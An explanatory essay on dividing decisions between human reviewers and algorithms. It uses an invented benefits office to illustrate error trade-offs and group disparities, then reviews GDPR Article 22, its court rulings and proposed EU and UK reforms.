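# Dividing decisions between human reviewers and algorithms: single cases, patterns across cases, and Article 22

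## How a decision is split between a reviewer and an algorithm

Welfare offices, lenders, employers, criminal courts and child protection agencies now make many decisions about people with the help of algorithms, statistical programs that use patterns in many past cases to score, sort or check cases. Often a human reviewer also examines a single case and can decide it or change its outcome. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, encourages this arrangement by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing.

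An organisation that uses both human reviewers and an algorithm has to divide the work between them. In one approach, the reviewers handle individual cases and the algorithm searches for patterns across thousands of cases, including patterns of discrimination.

### A benefits office

Take an invented benefits office that refuses 20% of applicants from group A and 26% of applicants from group B. A reviewer there handles 25 applicants from each group in a month. If his cases are typical, he can expect to see 5 refusals in group A and 6.5 in group B. Chance moves such small counts around by more than that. The usual yardstick is the standard error, roughly the size of the difference that chance alone tends to produce between two samples. For refusal rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, each taken from $n$ applicants, it is

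$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

With 25 applicants per group in a month, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, so the 6-point gap is half a standard error. In more than a third of such months, the reviewer would see no more refusals in group B than in group A. Pooling the whole office's decisions, 5,000 per group, reduces the standard error to 0.84 points. The same gap is then about seven standard errors, far more than chance could plausibly explain. To reach two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously, the reviewer would need about 390 applicants from each group, which is more than fifteen months of his work.

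Reading each file more carefully would not help the reviewer much, since every refusal may look defensible on its own. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), a set of psychological studies, describes the evidence in specific cases as often ambiguous. How the figures are presented also matters. In a 1994 experiment, *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, subjects saw the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of an invented company that underpaid one gender relative to its qualifications. They easily noticed a department in which the better-qualified gender earned less. They had more trouble noticing the underpayment in departments where the better-qualified gender did not earn less, although the figures showed it.

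The system cannot use facts that its form does not record. Suppose it refuses a woman's application because her latest payslip is missing, and the payslip is missing because she was in hospital. The form has no field for hospital stays. Another 5,000 records with the same fields would not distinguish her from an applicant who is hiding income, but a reviewer can phone her and ask. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law governs systems that combine humans and algorithms, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count this flexibility among the strengths of human decision-makers, who can bend a rule or consider a factor that a machine lacks or treats as out of scope.

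The model is appealing because the reviewer can supply the fact the system is missing, and the system can supply the cases the reviewer hasn't seen. The two problems may also be connected. If people in group B more often work for employers who issue payslips late, the payslip rule produces both the unfair single refusal and part of the six-point gap. The pooled figures would show the gap but not its cause, so somebody would still have to read the files.

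### Scores, thresholds and errors

The system in this office scores each application from 0 to 100, with higher scores for applicants it estimates are less likely to qualify. The office picks a threshold, and the system flags every application that scores above it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 applicants do not qualify. With the threshold at 70, the system flags 150 people, 80 of them correctly. The other 70 are false positives, because they do qualify. The 20 unqualified applicants it misses are false negatives. Lowering the threshold to 50 might catch 95 of the 100 unqualified applicants but also flag 205 people who qualify.

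That change would avoid 15 false negatives and add 135 false positives. Crootof and colleagues point out that the two kinds of error usually trade off in this way and often differ in seriousness. The higher threshold produces fewer mistakes in total, 90 rather than 210, but this count treats wrongly leaving a family without rent money as equal to making one payment in error. Any statement that a reviewer or a system is "more accurate" includes a choice about how to weigh the two kinds of error, whether or not anyone has made that choice deliberately.

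A disparity is a difference between groups in the rate of an outcome or of an error. The office's six-point gap is a disparity in refusals. Even if the refusal rates were equal, there could be another disparity, because a larger share of one group's refusals might fall on people who qualified. Whether the office has discriminated unlawfully depends on the reasons for the difference and on the law, so a disparity alone does not settle it.

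An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. Overrides allow the woman in hospital to get her benefit, but they can also let in the reviewer's own mistakes and prejudices. The opposite failing is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong. If the screen shows a score of 84 and the reviewer confirms the refusal even though the hospital's letter is in the file, he may well be showing automation bias. If there is no letter and he has no time to telephone, he lacks information, and warning him about automation bias will not help the applicant.

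The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mentions automation bias by name in its article on human oversight. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, notes that the article refers to it particularly for high-risk systems that give information or recommendations to human decision-makers. The bias is hard to detect from outside, because a reviewer who weighed the file and agreed with the score leaves much the same record as one who never opened it. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person actually made a given decision.

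### Four arrangements

Crootof and colleagues define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. Lawyers and engineers often use the term, but it covers set-ups that work quite differently. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies how these set-ups fail and argues that UK and EU law concentrates on certain ones that may not achieve what lawmakers want. The benefits office could choose among four arrangements, or combine them.

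| Arrangement | Steps | What the reviewer sees | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Application arrives → system scores it → system chooses its queue or lets it pass → reviewer decides the queued cases | The cases the system sends, in the order it sets | The reviewer, but only for cases that reach him |
| Advice | Application arrives → system shows a score or recommendation → reviewer reads the file → reviewer decides | Every case, together with the system's output | The reviewer, in every case |
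| On-request | Application arrives → system decides → applicant learns the result → applicant asks for review → reviewer looks again | The cases of people who ask | The reviewer, once someone has asked |
| Audit | Office finishes a batch of decisions → system searches them for patterns → reviewers examine what it finds → office corrects cases or rules | The patterns, and the finished cases behind them | The reviewers, after the decisions have taken effect |

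An algorithm that only sorts cases for human reviewers can influence outcomes without formally deciding them. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised higher-risk applicants more closely. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But Palmiotto reports that applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer for an answer. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

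Sorting also determines which errors reviewers can find. Norway's immigration directorate lets its system approve family immigration and citizenship applications automatically and sends only the rest to caseworkers. A caseworker can therefore approve an application that the system wrongly held back, but never sees one that it wrongly approved. Likewise, reviewers in the benefits office would catch false positives but miss false negatives, unless the office also sent them a random sample of the cases that passed.

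The advice arrangement formally gives the reviewer the most power, since he sees every file and makes every final decision, but its results depend on his overrides. If he never overrides the system, the office is paying more for the system's decisions and issuing them under a person's name. If he overrides it often, the outcome depends on whether he picks the right cases and is as willing to override for group B as for group A.

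Many laws rely on the on-request arrangement. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions and found that 12 explicitly include a right to human intervention. The arrangement requires few reviews because most people do not ask for one, but this also leaves errors uncorrected, and can do so unequally across groups. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups. Half of those in group A ask for a review, but only a quarter of those in group B do, perhaps because the letter is in a language they read poorly. A reviewer who never makes a mistake will reverse 50 refusals in group A and 25 in group B. That leaves 50 people wrongly refused in group A and 75 in group B, although the system alone had wrongly refused the same number in each.

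An audit arrangement is the one designed to find the six-point gap, because it works on the pooled decisions. The system examines what people, or other systems, have already done, which reverses the usual direction of checking. Reviewers who followed up the gap might pull a few hundred group B refusals, notice how many involve a missing payslip, and get the rule changed. The correction would come late for the people already refused. The model that leaves single cases to reviewers and patterns to the system needs some form of audit arrangement, because a system that only advises on each application as it arrives does not by itself compare how the office treats the two groups.

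### Fitts's list and the objection to it

The idea of dividing work between people and machines according to their strengths comes from aviation. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by Fitts (1951), ten psychologists planning research for the American air traffic system considered which tasks people should perform. Their answer included a list of eleven abilities. They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively (including computation) and doing many things at once.

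The list assigns perceiving patterns and drawing general principles from masses of data to humans, while the benefits-office model gives much of that work to the machine. This difference shows that such lists go out of date. The two contradict each other less than they seem to, though, because the 1951 report was referring to tasks like recognising one's own car in different light, and it warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

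Another passage in the report is closer to the modern model, although it is about dividing work among people. It recommends that the best-informed person decide, close to where the information arises. Pilots know about the ice on their own wings, while ground controllers know the traffic over a wide area. The reviewer who phones the applicant is like the pilot, and a system with 10,000 decisions in its database is like the controller.

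The authors also doubted that people make good monitors, arguing that they grow bored and inattentive in tasks with long idle stretches. They concluded that in general "machines should monitor humans", but called this a working principle to be tested, and according to the foreword, some readers would probably disagree. If the principle holds for office work, it is a reason to prefer audit arrangements to any set-up in which a reviewer approves hundreds of correct recommendations while waiting for a wrong one.

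The list became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend it as a simple theory that captures the main regularity of automation, that organisations automate what machines do better. They do not offer it as a method for designing a particular system. The critics they discuss go further and reject what they call the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. They argue that automating a task changes what the remaining people do and gives them new strengths and weaknesses.

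Crootof and colleagues apply this objection to law. They say policymakers fall into a "MABA-MABA trap" when they add a person to a decision because people are good at something the algorithm does badly. Systems that combine the two, they write, "can exacerbate the worst of each, while adding new sources of error". A reviewer's prejudice can undo the algorithm's consistency, or the reviewer may have no time to think because the algorithm works so quickly. People who rely on an algorithm for years may lose the skill they would need to correct it. Crootof and colleagues also find it odd to ask people to supervise a system that an organisation installed because it was supposed to outperform them.

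Their examples come largely from machinery. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took steps that uncovered the reactor core, partly because an instrument showed an open valve as closed and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. In sixteen known crashes, Tesla's driving software handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. A benefits reviewer has hours or days, so the danger of a split-second handover hardly applies to his work, but the danger of a faulty instrument does. A screen that shows "payslip missing", with nowhere to record a hospital stay, can lead a conscientious reviewer to the wrong decision. Nobody can therefore work out how well a team will perform by adding up the separate strengths of the human and the machine, though these examples don't prove that a team must do worse than its members.

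### Two claims about such teams

Supporters of dividing decisions in this way claim that a reviewer and an algorithm decide more accurately together than apart. The more demanding version of this claim is complementarity, which *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) defines as a strictly lower expected loss than either the person or the algorithm achieves alone. A team that only improves on the unaided reviewer does not meet this definition, because the office might do better still by using the algorithm alone.

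Correcting the system is only one of nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list for a person in the loop. A reviewer may also be there to protect the dignity of the person affected or to take responsibility for the result, and accuracy figures do not measure success at either.

The other claim for teams of reviewers and algorithms is that they discriminate less. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, made an early version of this argument for the algorithm's role. They wrote that with some kinds of algorithmic profiling, people can both identify and correct discrimination, in contrast to cases where it arises from human judgment. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) counters that adding a reviewer can bring human biases back in through overrides, and that UK data protection law gives firms an incentive to add one.

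A team can fulfil one of these claims but not the other. In the on-request example, the reviewer reduced the number of wrongly refused applicants from 200 to 125 but created a gap of 25 between two groups that had started with equal numbers.

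## What Article 22 requires and what is read into it

Article 22 grew out of Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. The directive required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and rested solely on automated data processing meant to evaluate, for instance, their work, creditworthiness or conduct. In 1992, while the directive was still a draft, the European Commission argued that computer output looks objective and hard to dispute, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and stop taking responsibility. This was an early description of automation bias, though the rule that followed still relied on human decision-makers.

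The right in Article 15 of the directive had little effect. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, describe it as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and widened the rule, which now applies whether or not the processing evaluates anyone's personal characteristics. It also added consent as a ground for automated decisions and spelled out what people subject to them can demand.

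### The four paragraphs

Paragraph 1 gives a person the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. A refusal of benefits has a legal effect. Recital 71, one of the explanatory notes that precede the GDPR's articles, lists online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit as examples of similarly significant effects. Because of the word "solely", paragraph 1 does not apply if an office only shows its reviewers a score and they actually make the decision.

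Paragraph 2 makes three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. For the contract and consent exceptions, paragraph 3 requires that the person can at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

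The benefits office from the earlier example could hardly use either of those exceptions, because its applicants have no contract with it and someone who needs rent money is not free to refuse consent. It would need a law that authorises automated decisions, and paragraph 3 does not guarantee a human reviewer for decisions made under such a law. The law must provide "suitable measures", but the GDPR does not define them, and Lazcoz and de Hert note that member states have taken different approaches. Recital 71 lists human intervention among the safeguards for decisions under any of the exceptions, but a recital only guides interpretation. Under the text of Article 22 alone, the woman whose payslip is missing has a weaker claim to a human reviewer against a public office than she would against an online lender.

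Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, in decisions that fall under the exceptions. An organisation may base such a decision on sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must add safeguards in both cases. Goodman and Flaxman saw two possible readings of this paragraph. The narrow reading covers only the sensitive fields themselves, so a lender could delete ethnicity and keep postcodes that largely reveal it. The broad reading also covers data that correlate with those fields, which could rule out much of the data that makes a prediction useful. The Court of Justice of the European Union moved towards the broad reading in 2022, when it treated published details that indirectly revealed a person's sexual orientation as sensitive data. Even the broad reading only limits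 the data used in a decision and does not oblige anyone to compare the results for different groups.

### Prohibition or right

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether paragraph 1 prohibits solely automated decisions or only lets people object to them. If it is a right to object, an office that no exception covers can let the system decide every application and assign a reviewer only when someone complains. If it is a prohibition, the office needs a reviewer in every case, even when the applicant never reads the decision letter.

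The wording supports reading Article 22 as a right to object. Paragraph 1 uses the word "right", and the article is in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of individuals. Luca Tosoni defended this reading in a 2021 paper. The article's structure supports the other reading, because paragraph 2 makes explicit consent an exception. If people had to object before the rule protected them, they could already accept an automated decision by staying silent, and asking for their explicit consent would add little. Paragraph 3 would also be strange, because it lets people whose cases fall under an exception request a human reviewer, which is roughly what a right to object would give everyone else.

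The Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data protection regulators that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced, adopted the prohibition reading in its 2017 guidelines, revised in 2018. As Lazcoz and de Hert report, most legal scholars agreed, and district courts in The Hague and Amsterdam followed. The Court of Justice settled the question in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case, discussed below. It held that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle, which can be infringed even if the person affected does not invoke it.

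### A reviewer in every case, or on request

Article 22 therefore brings people into decisions in two ways. Under paragraph 1, a human must take part before the decision is made, which Lazcoz and de Hert call a human in the loop. Under the exceptions, the system decides alone and a human steps in afterwards if the affected person asks, which they call a human out of the loop, or on request. These are close to the advice and on-request arrangements described earlier.

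On-request review and a human in the loop each have a weakness if the law treats them purely as individual rights. On-request review happens only if people ask for it. With a human in the loop, the person affected cannot see the review, because, as Lazcoz and de Hert point out, the GDPR gives her no right to be told that a reviewer took part or to have access to him. An applicant whose refusal is signed by a caseworker cannot easily learn whether he spent twenty minutes or two seconds on her file.

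Lazcoz and de Hert conclude that lawyers should treat human intervention mainly as part of the controller's accountability. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes it responsible for complying with the regulation's principles and being able to show that it does. They find support in the Commission's preparatory work for the 1995 directive, where they identify two grounds for human intervention: people should be able to contest decisions about themselves and, more importantly in their view, organisations should not lose control over their own decisions.

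Their main tool is the data protection impact assessment, a written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing begins. The office would state what its reviewers are supposed to do, check whether they can do it, and keep checking for as long as the system runs. If the checks showed that reviewers never changed anything, the office would have to stop describing its decisions as human and look for an exception in paragraph 2.

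This has an advantage over a right that each applicant must enforce alone, because it puts the burden on the office, which holds the records. But the office assesses itself, and the GDPR does not require it to publish the assessment. An office that saves money through quick confirmations has little reason to look hard for evidence that they are too quick. Lazcoz and de Hert accept that impact assessments have limitations and that human intervention will not work without wider governance.

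### What makes involvement meaningful

Article 22 does not define how much a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated. The usual test comes from the Working Party's guidelines. A controller cannot avoid the article by inventing human involvement, and a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies a system's output without any real influence on the result. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

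A Dutch court applied a similar standard to four Uber drivers who challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems had flagged possible fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The court thus placed the burden of proof on Uber rather than on the drivers.

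A reviewer whose job description gives him full authority to override the score can still fail this test, even with years of experience. Suppose he has to clear all 150 of the benefits office's flagged applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves three minutes for each. He has no time to telephone the woman who was in hospital, so he lacks relevant data that a call would have given him. The number of overrides is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reviewer who changes 2% of the recommendations may be rubber-stamping, or the system may be right 98% of the time. To tell these apart, the office would have to give a sample of cases to other reviewers who cannot see the score, and compare their decisions with his.

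### When a score counts as the decision

The Working Party's test applies to the person at the end of the process. In SCHUFA (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice looked at an earlier stage. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells this score to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

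The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that had referred the case had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the person could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the agency calculated the score.

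This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off at the end. An organisation that sells a fraud score to benefits offices might now be making decisions under Article 22 if the offices almost always follow the score. "Draws strongly" plainly covers a lender that follows a low score nearly every time, but the ruling leaves the threshold unclear. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a reviewer who reads each file and agrees with the score in 85% of cases, because he may be relying on the score or reaching the same view independently. Settling this requires the same evidence about reviewers' behaviour as the test of meaningful involvement.

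In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court explained what a person can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment suggested that she could not pay. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her a complex formula is not enough, though it may be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

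The Court tied this explanation to paragraph 3 of Article 22, since a person can hardly contest a decision if she does not know the reasons for it. For the applicant in the benefits office, the useful explanation would be that the system would have passed her if she had submitted a payslip from the latest month. She could then send the hospital's letter. But she would not learn from the explanation about the six-point gap between groups A and B. Each refused applicant in group B could receive a truthful account of her own missing payslip without learning that the payslip rule leads to refusals more often in group B.

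### The Uber fine

The largest test of the prohibition so far again concerns Uber, which the Dutch data protection authority fined €824,990,000, as the European Data Protection Board reported in October 2026 in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began when a French human rights league submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

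The authority found that, in incidents between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when they detected possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the low ratings persisted, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were closed, which is why the authority treated even a temporary block as significant enough for Article 22. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the violations. It has appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

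The size of the fine is strong evidence against the old complaint that Article 22 is a second-class right. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of individuals' rights, and this case shows that a regulator will use Article 22 as a main ground for a very large fine. The case also shows how slowly the protection works. Some drivers complained about events that happened eight years before the Board's report, but a driver who lost his account for a month in 2018 needed a reviewer during that month.

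The legal findings concern a missing reviewer and missing information. They do not establish whether the ratings were biased, although customers' prejudices could easily lower the scores of some groups of drivers. A reviewer who checked only whether a driver's average had fallen below the limit would confirm the deactivation even if prejudice had caused the low average.

### Who has to look for patterns

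Article 22 thus supports only half of the model in which people review single cases and the system looks for patterns across them. It can entitle a person to human review of her own case, but it does not require anyone to search thousands of cases for discrimination, so citing it for the whole model reads something into it. Goodman and Flaxman come close to a legal basis for such a search when they combine paragraph 4 with recital 71 and argue that algorithmic profiling can make discrimination easier to find. Lazcoz and de Hert connect human review with continuing assessment of the whole system, but they base this on the accountability principle and the impact assessment.

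The four arrangements described earlier stand in quite different positions under the article.

| Arrangement | Position under Article 22 |
|---|---|
| Sorting | The prohibition covers refusals that no reviewer sees, and may cover the score itself if the later decision draws strongly on it |
| Advice | The prohibition does not apply if the reviewer's involvement is meaningful |
| On-request | The organisation needs one of the exceptions in paragraph 2 |
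| Audit | The article neither requires nor forbids it |

Other texts come closer to requiring a search for patterns across cases. Recital 71 says that controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures for profiling and prevent discriminatory effects based on ethnic origin, religion, health and several other characteristics, though it does not list sex or age. The Working Party's guidelines go further in interpreting the "suitable measures" that paragraph 3 requires. They recommend that controllers frequently check their data for bias, audit their algorithms and regularly review the accuracy of their decisions.

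The measures in paragraph 3 apply only to solely automated decisions that an exception allows. If an office adds meaningful human review to every case, its decisions fall outside Article 22, and this reading no longer provides a basis for the recommended audits. Yet the office may need them just as much, because its outcomes now depend on the reviewers' patterns as well as the system's.

Impact assessments partly close this gap. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one when an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. It omits the word "solely", so the duty also covers a system that advises reviewers. The assessment must address risks to people's rights and freedoms, and the GDPR's recitals include discrimination among those risks. An office could therefore use the assessment to plan a comparison of refusal rates.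 But Article 35 does not require that comparison or set the difference in rates that should lead to action. An office could write that it had considered discrimination and removed ethnicity from its form, without comparing refusal rates.

The AI Act sets more detailed duties for high-risk systems, which include many used for public benefits, recruitment and credit scoring. Its Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop these systems or have them developed, to make effective human oversight possible by design. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions describe the single-case reviewer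 much more fully than Article 22 does, but a person who monitors the system as a whole could also meet them.

Article 10, on data, covers the search for patterns. It requires providers to examine the data they use to train, validate and test a high-risk system for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. In its original 2024 wording, the article also lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission matters because an organisation that does not know people's ethnic origin cannot easily measure whether it refuses one ethnic group more often.

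These duties fall mainly on the developer and concern the system's data. The six-point gap in the benefits office arises from finished decisions, including the reviewers' overrides, so finding no bias in the training data would not rule it out. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. It also proposed postponing the high-risk duties, originally due to begin in August 2026, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and recruitment. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the Council adopted the resulting changes to the AI Act on 29 June 2026, and they entered into force on 27 July.

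Regulators and courts can sometimes address effects on groups in other ways. Lazcoz and de Hert describe a €2.6 million fine that the Italian data protection authority imposed in 2021 on Foodinho, a food delivery platform, for using discriminatory algorithms to manage its riders. Among other violations, the authority found that Foodinho had not provided the safeguards in paragraph 3. They also cite the 2020 judgment of the Hague District Court on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefits and tax fraud. The court assessed the legislation behind SyRI under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and considered it irrelevant for that purpose whether Article 22 applied. An organisation that avoids Article 22 by using a human reviewer is therefore still subject to other laws.

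### Green's objection to oversight policies

All these rules assume that a person can do what the law requires. Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, tested that assumption against 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned controversial tools in the United States, namely risk scores in criminal justice and a screening tool for child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. He found the documents by searching for recent legislation and following up academic and news reports, so they show what prominent policies look like but are not a random sample.

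He sorted the policies into three approaches. The least demanding restricts solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another stresses that human decision-makers keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The strictest requires human involvement to be meaningful. A Washington State law, for example, allows state and local agencies to use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only if those decisions receive "meaningful human review".

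Green objects that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot reliably perform any of these functions. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift the blame for errors onto the employees who are supposed to catch them. On this view, adding a reviewer to a bad benefits system may be worse than adding nobody, because without the reviewer the office might have had to defend the system itself.

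The strength of the objection depends on experiments and field records discussed in later sections, including experiments on whether oversight stops discrimination. The objection is also limited in scope, because Green defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, which describes the reviewer in an advice arrangement. Auditors who examine 10,000 finished decisions have a different task, and evidence that a caseworker defers to an algorithm's score does not show that auditors would fail at theirs.

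Green wants oversight by institutions to become the main safeguard, though he does not propose removing people and relying on algorithms alone. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and show evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had been able to examine the justification and a democratic process had approved it. Lazcoz and de Hert also want evidence that human intervention works, but they would leave controllers to produce it through their own impact assessments. Green's process is slower and more expensive, but makes it harder for an agency to approve its own reviewers.

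### Proposed changes in the EU

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR itself, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have replaced Article 22's "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision with a list of the conditions under which such decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that this shifts the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The exceptions would largely stay the same, so the change is partly one of emphasis. But emphasis can affect borderline cases, because courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

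The proposal would also make the contract exception easier to use. A bank can employ staff to decide on loans, so on a strict reading of the current text, the bank would struggle to show that full automation is necessary for the loan contract. Under the Commission's wording, automation could count as necessary even if a human could have made the decision.

Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute, in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to four past workplace cases. They argue that in the case of the deactivated Uber drivers, the company could have claimed that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though people could have done the work. That would have strengthened Uber's legal position, but a company that relies on the contract exception must still offer human intervention and a chance to contest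 the decision. The Dutch court had found that nobody heard the drivers.

The change met resistance among member states. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval that the change to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone from the first compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. An amendment was back by May in a different form. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text dated 21 May, drops the Commission's most visible change by returning to the language of a "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions, and it moves the exceptions into the same paragraph. A recital keeps the Commission's point about contracts, that a controller is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. This point would probably matter more to a lender or a platform than the change that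 was dropped. The recital adds that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should choose the less intrusive one.

The Council agreed its negotiating position (ST 14756/2026) on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. His article and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* concentrate on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a joint draft report by two European Parliament committees in June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The trilogue, the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission,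 can begin only after that, so the present Article 22 remains in force.

### The United Kingdom's replacement

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with new Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22 generally prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, whereas the new articles allow most of them if the organisation tells the person about the decision, lets her make representations and contest it, and offers human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data remain subject to stricter conditions, closer to the old rule.

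The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, a test that EU law leaves to guidelines and courts. In judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. A caseworker merely confirming a risk score should therefore not make the decision a human one, though the Act leaves it to later regulations and the courts to decide what level of involvement is enough.

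The change gives firms less reason to add a reviewer to escape the restriction on automated decisions, an incentive that *Unequal Uncertainty* criticises. A UK lender that does not use sensitive data can now leave the reviewer out and wait for customers to ask for one. That protects customers from a reviewer whose overrides might be biased, but whether errors are corrected then depends on who asks, which can leave more mistakes uncorrected in one group than in another, as in the benefits office.

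## Arguments for leaving single cases to people

A UK lender that has people review loan decisions only when customers ask might make fewer mistakes than one whose reviewers check every loan. But if organisations owe people human judgment for reasons other than accuracy, the first lender's customers have still lost something.

### Individual justice

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, gives one such reason. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Much of the reasoning appears in an earlier paper, Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

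1. Individual justice requires a decision-maker to assess a person on her own circumstances, setting aside what happened with people like her.
2. A statistical system gives the same output to everyone with the same recorded features, because it treats them like past people who shared those features.
3. Recording more features makes the comparison group smaller but does not remove the comparison.
4. A human can look at information the system does not consider, and can weigh mitigating circumstances in ways it cannot.
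5. A process that aims at individual justice therefore needs human judgment.

An applicant's payslip may be missing because she was in hospital. Her score is based on past applicants with records like hers, so a reviewer cannot tell from it why her own payslip is missing. In an essay on profiling, Binns argues more generally that patterns in a population do not explain any single person's behaviour.

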